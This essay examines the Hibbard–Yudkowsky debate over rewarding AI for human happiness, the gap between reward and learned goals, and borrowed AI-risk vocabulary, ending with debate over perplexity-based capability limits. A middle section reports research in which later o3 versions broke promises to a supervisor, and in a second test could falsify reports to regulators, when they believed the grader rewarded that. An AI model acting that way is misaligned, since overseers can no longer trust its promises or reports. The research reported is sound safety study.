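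On 7 June Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He thought the smiley-face AI combined general brilliance with an absurd failure to recognize people. He gave up hard-wired recognition but kept long-term human happiness as the basic value, and listed six conditions that a fair example should meet. One was that the AI should count dead people as maximally unhappy. If three people have happiness levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is about 0.63. Killing the third person would raise the average to 0.9 if the dead didn't count, but lower it to 0.6 if they counted as 0.

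Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 subscriber, objected that an AI meeting all six conditions could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that he meant long-term life satisfaction, which people recognize in someone who is active and has love, meaningful work and good conversation. Powell thought permanent stimulation would count as long-term satisfaction too. Hibbard asked why an AI that understood people as well as Powell did would do something they clearly wouldn't want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's AI cared only about what makes them happy.

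Yudkowsky gave his most careful answer on 12 June. He argued that any computer can tell a picture of a smiley face from a picture of a smiling person, because the pixels differ, but that this does not determine how the AI will classify them. Suppose its trainers show it human smiles as positive examples, and dogs, cats and boats as negative ones. These examples fit both a rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts smiley faces.

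Even tiny pictures allow many such rules. Four black-and-white pixels can form 16 pictures, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those into smiles and everything else. If a trainer labels 12 of the pictures, 16 of those ways still fit every label. Which one the program adopts depends on how it learns, so a larger computer running the same learning method may make the same choice. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design had the same flaw, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as human agreement. The design does seem vulnerable to this, because the AI's current idea of a human determines whose agreement counts. If the AI ever mistook a speaker for a person, the speaker's message would help confirm the mistake.

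In his last reply, on 15 June, Hibbard argued that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley face isn't a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as they do if agreeing with them earned its reward. This was his best argument, because an AI that can ask people about unfamiliar cases isn't limited to its early training examples. But it has to ask before it acts, and to seek people's honest opinion more than their approval.

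In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) repeated that the AI Yudkowsky described was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

### The three words

The replacement test separates several questions that the two men argued about together.

| Word | What it could mean | What else it could mean | What remains in dispute |
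|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize | Tell a human smile from a smiley face | Count only the human smile, as people would | Whether a trained system would classify unfamiliar cases as people do |
| Happiness | Pleasure | A life that people consider satisfying | What an AI promoting either would do to people, and whether they would want it |
| Reinforcement | A signal that adjusts a system in training | What the system tries to get | Whether training with a signal makes a system pursue that signal |

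The charge of contradiction depends on the word "recognize". An AI could tell smiley faces from people perfectly and still value both, much as you can know that a drink contains no sugar and still enjoy its sweetness. This could happen in Hibbard's 2001 design, in which a relatively simple machine would learn to judge happiness and a far more intelligent one would then have those judgments as its values. Yudkowsky suggested replacing "recognize as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard agreed that this was better. They still disagreed about whether intelligence and training would produce that result.

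The dispute over "happiness" was only partly about words. Even if Powell and Hibbard had used separate words for pleasure and life satisfaction, they would still have disagreed about whether making people satisfied is enough if they say they want something else. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that even an AI with exactly Hibbard's idea of a smile would fail, because it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This is a good objection to rewarding smiles but a weaker objection to rewarding life satisfaction.

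Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as reinforcement learning. Hibbard used the term for a very general kind of problem, and counted evolution and the scientific method as examples. He used "supervised" for any training in which the reward comes from an outside trainer. Yudkowsky had particular learning methods in mind. So when Hibbard said reinforcement learning was adequate for intelligence and Yudkowsky denied it, they were partly talking about different things. Hibbard also thought the usual kind of neural network was certainly inadequate. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, and companies train them partly by reinforcement learning.

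### Hibbard's own correction

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his AI would maximize its reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. He credited the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. Powell's example of the pleasure centers, given six years earlier, was a case of this problem. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument, but considered it moot now that he had found the true error.

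Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, from the same year, sets out a replacement with two stages. One system learns a model of the world, including what each person values, but doesn't act. A second system acts, and it evaluates each possible future by the values people had when the system was created. Suppose Ana would rate a future in which she is permanently drugged at 0.1 today, but at 1 once she was drugged. The old design would count that future as 1 and the new design would count it as 0.1, so an AI with the new design would gain nothing by changing her values.

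This deals with the error Hibbard had admitted, but not with Yudkowsky's main worry, because the model of Ana still has to predict correctly what she would think of futures unlike anything she has seen. Hibbard said he couldn't prove that his design avoided all unintended behavior, but he kept the idea of learning from people. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), he argued that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically.

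Yudkowsky's institute gave the 2012 paper its prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that people had largely forgotten the paper, but that he felt vindicated because the AI researcher Stuart Russell had published very similar ideas.

Something like Hibbard's 2004 design has also been proposed again. The post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to let users' satisfaction adjust an AI's reward function as it learns, and argues that the plan won't work.

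### Reward and goal

In 2006 Hibbard and Yudkowsky both generally assumed that a trained AI would pursue whatever earned it rewards. Hibbard expected this to make the AI care about people, and Yudkowsky expected it to make the AI produce smiley faces. In the mathematics of Hibbard's 2012 paper the assumption is true by definition, because a reinforcement-learning agent is one whose utility function equals its reward. But a neural network trained by reinforcement learning needn't contain such a function. The reward changes the network during training, which doesn't by itself determine what the trained network will try to do.

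Vladimir Mikulik's essay "Utility ≠ Reward" (2019) made explicit that a system can learn a goal of its own, which may differ from the reward used to train it. In "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward is better understood as strengthening certain ways of thinking and acting than as something the system necessarily wants. "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs" (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

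The coin program's reward was correct, but the program learned the wrong goal. In the smiley-face story, the reward itself is wrong because it comes from a faulty judge of happiness. Fixing the judge would not guarantee that the AI learned a good goal, which weakens Hibbard's plan. Yudkowsky's specific prediction is also weakened, because an AI trained with the faulty judge might have learned to seek something other than smiley faces that earned rewards in training, such as its trainers' company.

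### A test on OpenAI's o3

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training makes a model follow its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is usually hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to help users and one whose goal is a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helping users.

The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents covered users' preferences too because a model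 told only about the grader might have concluded that users liked the same style.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed much less over the run.

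The most striking test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies of the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others believed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
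|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly mattered when they made it believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports checks of the method on models that other people had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one of these models, the average difference in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. But the evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also change a model in unintended ways, although the researchers tested several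 alternative explanations and found none that accounted for the rise.

These results count against Hibbard's charge of contradiction. In one transcript, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would probably just run the tests, and then broke its promise. A system can therefore understand what its developers want and still act on a different standard that its training favored.

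The results are much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario, because the experiment didn't test how a model classifies things it has never seen, and o3 didn't mistake an imitation for the real thing. It acted on its beliefs about what the grader would reward, increasingly so during training, so researchers have to measure whether a system pursues its reward. For Hibbard's 2004 design, that means measuring whether an AI rewarded for human agreement came to care about people's actual opinions or only about getting their approval. The two would look the same until the AI found an easier way to get approval.

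## Whether the borrowed terms helped or harmed the debate

When Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about what a superintelligence would value, no such machine existed and no field had a vocabulary for it. They borrowed words like "reinforcement", and as a result they misunderstood each other for part of June 2006. Whether such borrowing is worth the confusion is an old question in AI, where researchers have worried about their vocabulary since at least the 1970s.

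### Wishful names

Drew McDermott, the computer scientist who argued in 2012 that "extendible methods" would require P = NP, had made fun of his colleagues' language decades earlier in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). He placed the whole field on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". One of his targets was the "wishful mnemonic". Programmers were naming parts of their programs "understand" or "theorem". In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Paine (2009) explains that such names describe what programmers would like the program to do, not what it does.

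McDermott said that a programmer who had named a loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 understood something. He thought the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program of the 1950s, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

This is much like the replacement test, except that one person can do it alone. It also has the advantage that you can read G0034's code to find out what it does, whereas nobody on SL4 in 2008 could inspect a superintelligence.

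Forty years later the field was far more successful, but the habit persisted. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained about "suggestive definitions", new technical terms whose everyday meaning implies something nobody has argued for. One of their examples is "reading comprehension". Researchers who examined a well-known reading comprehension test found that a single sentence of the passage was enough to answer 73% of the questions. Only 2% required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

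They also objected to using precise terms loosely, which is closer to what happened with "NP-hard". "Covariate shift" means that a model's inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. A cat detector trained on daytime photographs faces covariate shift at night, because the pictures are darker but a cat should still be labeled a cat. An influential paper on neural networks used the term for changes in inputs more generally, and became the first Google Scholar result for "covariate shift".

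A third complaint was about "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack several meanings together. Lipton and Steinhardt criticized Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for an equation in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. They pointed out that this assumes intelligence and optimization power are each a single quantity. Later experience seems to support the criticism, because economists and forecasters had to replace "intelligence" with the efficiency of software before they had anything to estimate.

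Hanson, who had disagreed with Yudkowsky about abstractions in 2008, made a broader complaint in *Vet Abstractions*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that academics challenge and test a new abstraction before they accept it, while educated people talking outside universities often introduce one and argue from it with much less testing. He called this his main criticism of AI risk discussions. His first suggestion was to look for examples and check whether the abstract claims hold for them.

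Hanson's advice is good, but the people he was criticizing sometimes followed it. Readers tested Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits on pocket calculators, bottle caps and oil refineries, and found real faults. Hanson's post doesn't identify an abstraction that misled anyone. A commenter added that academic standing is no guarantee either, since learned physicians got most of medicine wrong for centuries. The commenter saw a better safeguard in a connection to something people can check, such as an experiment or a proof.

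### Words that come before their definitions

The philosopher Richard Boyd defended loose borrowing in "Metaphor and Theory Change" (1979). He argued that some scientific metaphors only help to teach a theory that scientists could state without them, while others are part of the theory because nobody yet knows how to say the same thing literally. His main examples came from psychologists who described thought as information processing and memory as storage. They couldn't have defined these terms exactly for a brain, but they could use them to work out what to look for.

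Boyd believed that a word can refer to something real before anyone can define it, as people talked about water before they knew its chemistry. But he thought scientists should have good evidence of an important similarity before they borrow a word, and should keep investigating what the similarity is. They should also be prepared to find that it doesn't exist, or that several similarities need separate names. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, replied in the same volume that he agreed that metaphor was important but doubted that nature comes already divided into parts for words to fit.

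The genetic code shows how well borrowing a term can go. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote that chromosomes contain a "code-script" for the whole organism. He didn't know what the signs in this code were, but he used Morse code to show how a few kinds of sign could specify a great deal. Groups of up to four dots and dashes give 30 combinations (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). After the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, the comparison suggested a way to calculate how many bases are needed to specify an amino acid. DNA has four bases and proteins have 20 standard amino acids. Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, too few for the amino acids, and triplets give 64.

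By 1966 biologists had worked out what all 64 triplets mean. Sixty-one stand for amino acids and three mark the end of the chain. Francis Crick later admitted that "code" was the wrong word, since cryptographers would call such a system a cipher, but he thought "genetic code" sounded more intriguing. The borrowed term did no harm, because biologists could make artificial RNA, put it in a cell extract and see which protein came out.

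Among the terms from the AI debate, "recursion" comes closest to this pattern. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor was loose in 2008, and researchers now estimate a quantity that serves much the same purpose. But it is unclear how much the loose word contributed to those estimates. The model the researchers use dates from 1995, before SL4 existed. The archives show that people used the word before others made the estimates, but not that the word led to them.

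Lipton and Steinhardt also conceded something to Boyd's side. Some readers of their drafts had suggested that faster, messier research might make more progress than careful research. The two agreed that perhaps the people who generate ideas need not be the ones who tidy them up, and wrote that they would rather see an idea shared in a way that breaks their rules than not shared at all.

### What people inferred

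A borrowed term would do the clearest harm if it led someone to a false conclusion. Some cases look like this, such as when a LessWrong skeptic in 2012 went straight from "NP-hard" to the prediction that computers would not improve quickly at protein folding. But the skeptic might have doubted it anyway and cited complexity theory because it was a readily available argument. People often find arguments for things they already believe, so we can't tell from a comment alone whether the term caused the belief.

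Another LessWrong discussion shows more clearly how a word affected an argument. A participant listed six assumptions about technology and assigned each a probability. One, at about 90%, was that human intelligence is primarily responsible for technology. Multiplying the probabilities gave a better than 80% chance that people could in principle build machines much better than themselves at developing technology. Someone objected that technology would not advance twice as fast if everybody thought twice as fast, because building and testing things takes longer than designing them. The first participant replied that if that was what "intelligence" meant, three of the six assumptions probably needed rewriting without the word.

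Two people had read the same sentence differently, and one had already assigned it a probability. The objection exposed the ambiguity within a few messages. But that person didn't report a new probability, so we can't tell whether the clarification changed the conclusion.

Other disagreements evidently didn't depend on the vocabulary. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, sent researchers a questionnaire about AI risk and published their answers. He asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, which is roughly the claim behind "recursive self-improvement" put in ordinary words. Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, put the chance at practically zero. He didn't think even superhuman introspection could greatly increase intelligence, because a mind has to try things in the world to find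 out what works.

Littman's objection is about how machines learn, and it resembles what others had told Yudkowsky about laboratory work and chip simulations. Shane Legg of DeepMind took the danger much more seriously. When asked about the chance of human extinction from badly made AI, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. Both men were machine learning experts, so a layman's misunderstanding of technical terms can't explain their disagreement.

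Nobody seems to have tested whether the borrowed terms made the early arguments more persuasive. An experiment could give one group an argument with the term and another group the same argument without it. Studies of metaphors for crime have had mixed results. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report that described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus, and readers of the "beast" version were more likely to recommend tougher policing. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no overall effect of the metaphor. Since the influence of even a vivid comparison is uncertain under controlled conditions, we should be cautious about claiming that "optimization process" persuaded anyone on a mailing list.

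### Who had to prove what

A technical term can also shift the burden of proof. A LessWrong commenter complained that the phrase "really powerful optimization process" did this for people who feared AI. McDermott had objected to the name UNDERSTAND on similar grounds, because a programmer who uses it assumes what he was supposed to demonstrate.

Skeptics benefited from the same effect. A skeptic can write in one sentence that the halting problem rules out runaway self-improvement, while a proper answer has to explain what the theorem does and doesn't cover. Gwern's answer to the arguments from complexity is a long essay. Of the three possible effects, the archives seem to support this one best, because we can see who wrote the explanations. Yet nobody on a blog can enforce a burden of proof. In 2008 Yudkowsky simply told the reader who brought up the halting problem that he was out of his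 depth, and the debate with Hanson went on.

In his questionnaire, Kruel asked researchers how important it was to make AI "provably friendly" before building one that could radically modify itself. "Provably" comes from mathematics, where a proof starts from exact definitions, and nobody had an exact definition of "friendly". A researcher who thought such a proof impossible would have had to dispute the question before answering it. The phrase could therefore have affected the answers, but there is no evidence that it did, because Kruel had no second version of the question to compare.

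### Which experts took part

Borrowed terms might have put some specialists off, but they gave others something to correct. McDermott joined in after Chalmers wrote about "extendible methods", and Aaronson responded to claims about P and NP. But Jed Harris, probably the most useful outside expert in the 2008 debate, joined by answering Yudkowsky's question about what Intel would do with computers from 1998. Anyone could understand that question without knowing what "recursion" meant.

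We don't have comparable records of people who stayed out of the debate. Kruel's interviews include only the researchers who replied. Those who didn't may have disliked the vocabulary, disliked the topic, or been too busy to answer unsolicited email.

Later surveys provide a little evidence about the terms' effect. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 machine learning researchers introductory readings on AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer pieces written for machine learning researchers, which were more technical and less philosophical, and an essay series by Steinhardt did best. This suggests that presentation matters to experts. But the pieces also differed in their authors, arguments and length, so the preference may have had little to do with terminology.

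Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Perhaps learning the concepts makes people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about them. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the AI safety community's forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions support one another and spread ideas, but it does not isolate the effect of any term. Familiarity with the community's terms is a fair sign of contact with it, but doesn't show whether the terms drew people in or kept them out.

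### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

Perplexity, a very exact term, entered the debate in November 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested it as a shared measure for limiting how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. They called it the "closest approximation of model IQ". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that AI companies agree on such limits to preserve human control while AI keeps improving. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

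Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × ... × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their inverses are 2, 4 and 8, which multiply to 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

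Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

The idea has a respectable basis. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the ability of modern AI comes from training one very good predictor on a huge amount of text. A better predictor can also compress text into fewer bits, as Shannon's work implies. In 2008, Matt Mahoney suggested on the SL4 mailing list that compressing Wikipedia could be a test for self-improving programs. Unlike Yudkowsky's bits of optimization power, perplexity is something a company can calculate.

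In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on unseen text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity went from falling roughly 2% a year to falling roughly 14% a year.

Equal falls in loss need not be equal gains in ability, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's models are becoming more intelligent seven times as fast. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right answer a probability of 32% and a wrong one 34%. If the right answer rises to 36% and the wrong one stays at 34%, the loss falls by only 0.12, but the model's first choice is now correct. If the right answer instead rises from 60% to 90%, the loss falls by 0.41, but the first choice doesn't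 change.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

Perplexity also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. If a model gives a 500-token document a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that is 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. If the same document is divided into 400 longer tokens, the figures rise to 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of 5.7, although the model predicts the document equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The choice of text matters too, since a model can get better at predicting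 code without improving equally at everything else.

Perplexity is an especially odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token and found that the participants did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this standard AI passed people before 2020, when it could barely write a working program. A limit could still be based on perplexity as a way to compare models, but somebody would have to decide separately which level is too far above people.

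Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. He mainly objected that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, and the loss doesn't measure what it learns at that stage.

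The table combines figures from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

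A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored higher. Kaplan also worried that companies could change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. And if only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unwanted behavior. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

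Adams had complained that year that "intelligence" isn't a technical term. Perplexity is one, but people can still misuse it by treating a good prediction score as a measure of everything they are worried about. Pachocki proposed using loss along with other measurements, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggest. Even without the words "intelligence" and "IQ", they would still disagree on an empirical question: how well the loss of an unfinished model predicts the danger of the finished one. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These are harder to define than perplexity but more closely related to the purpose of the limits.
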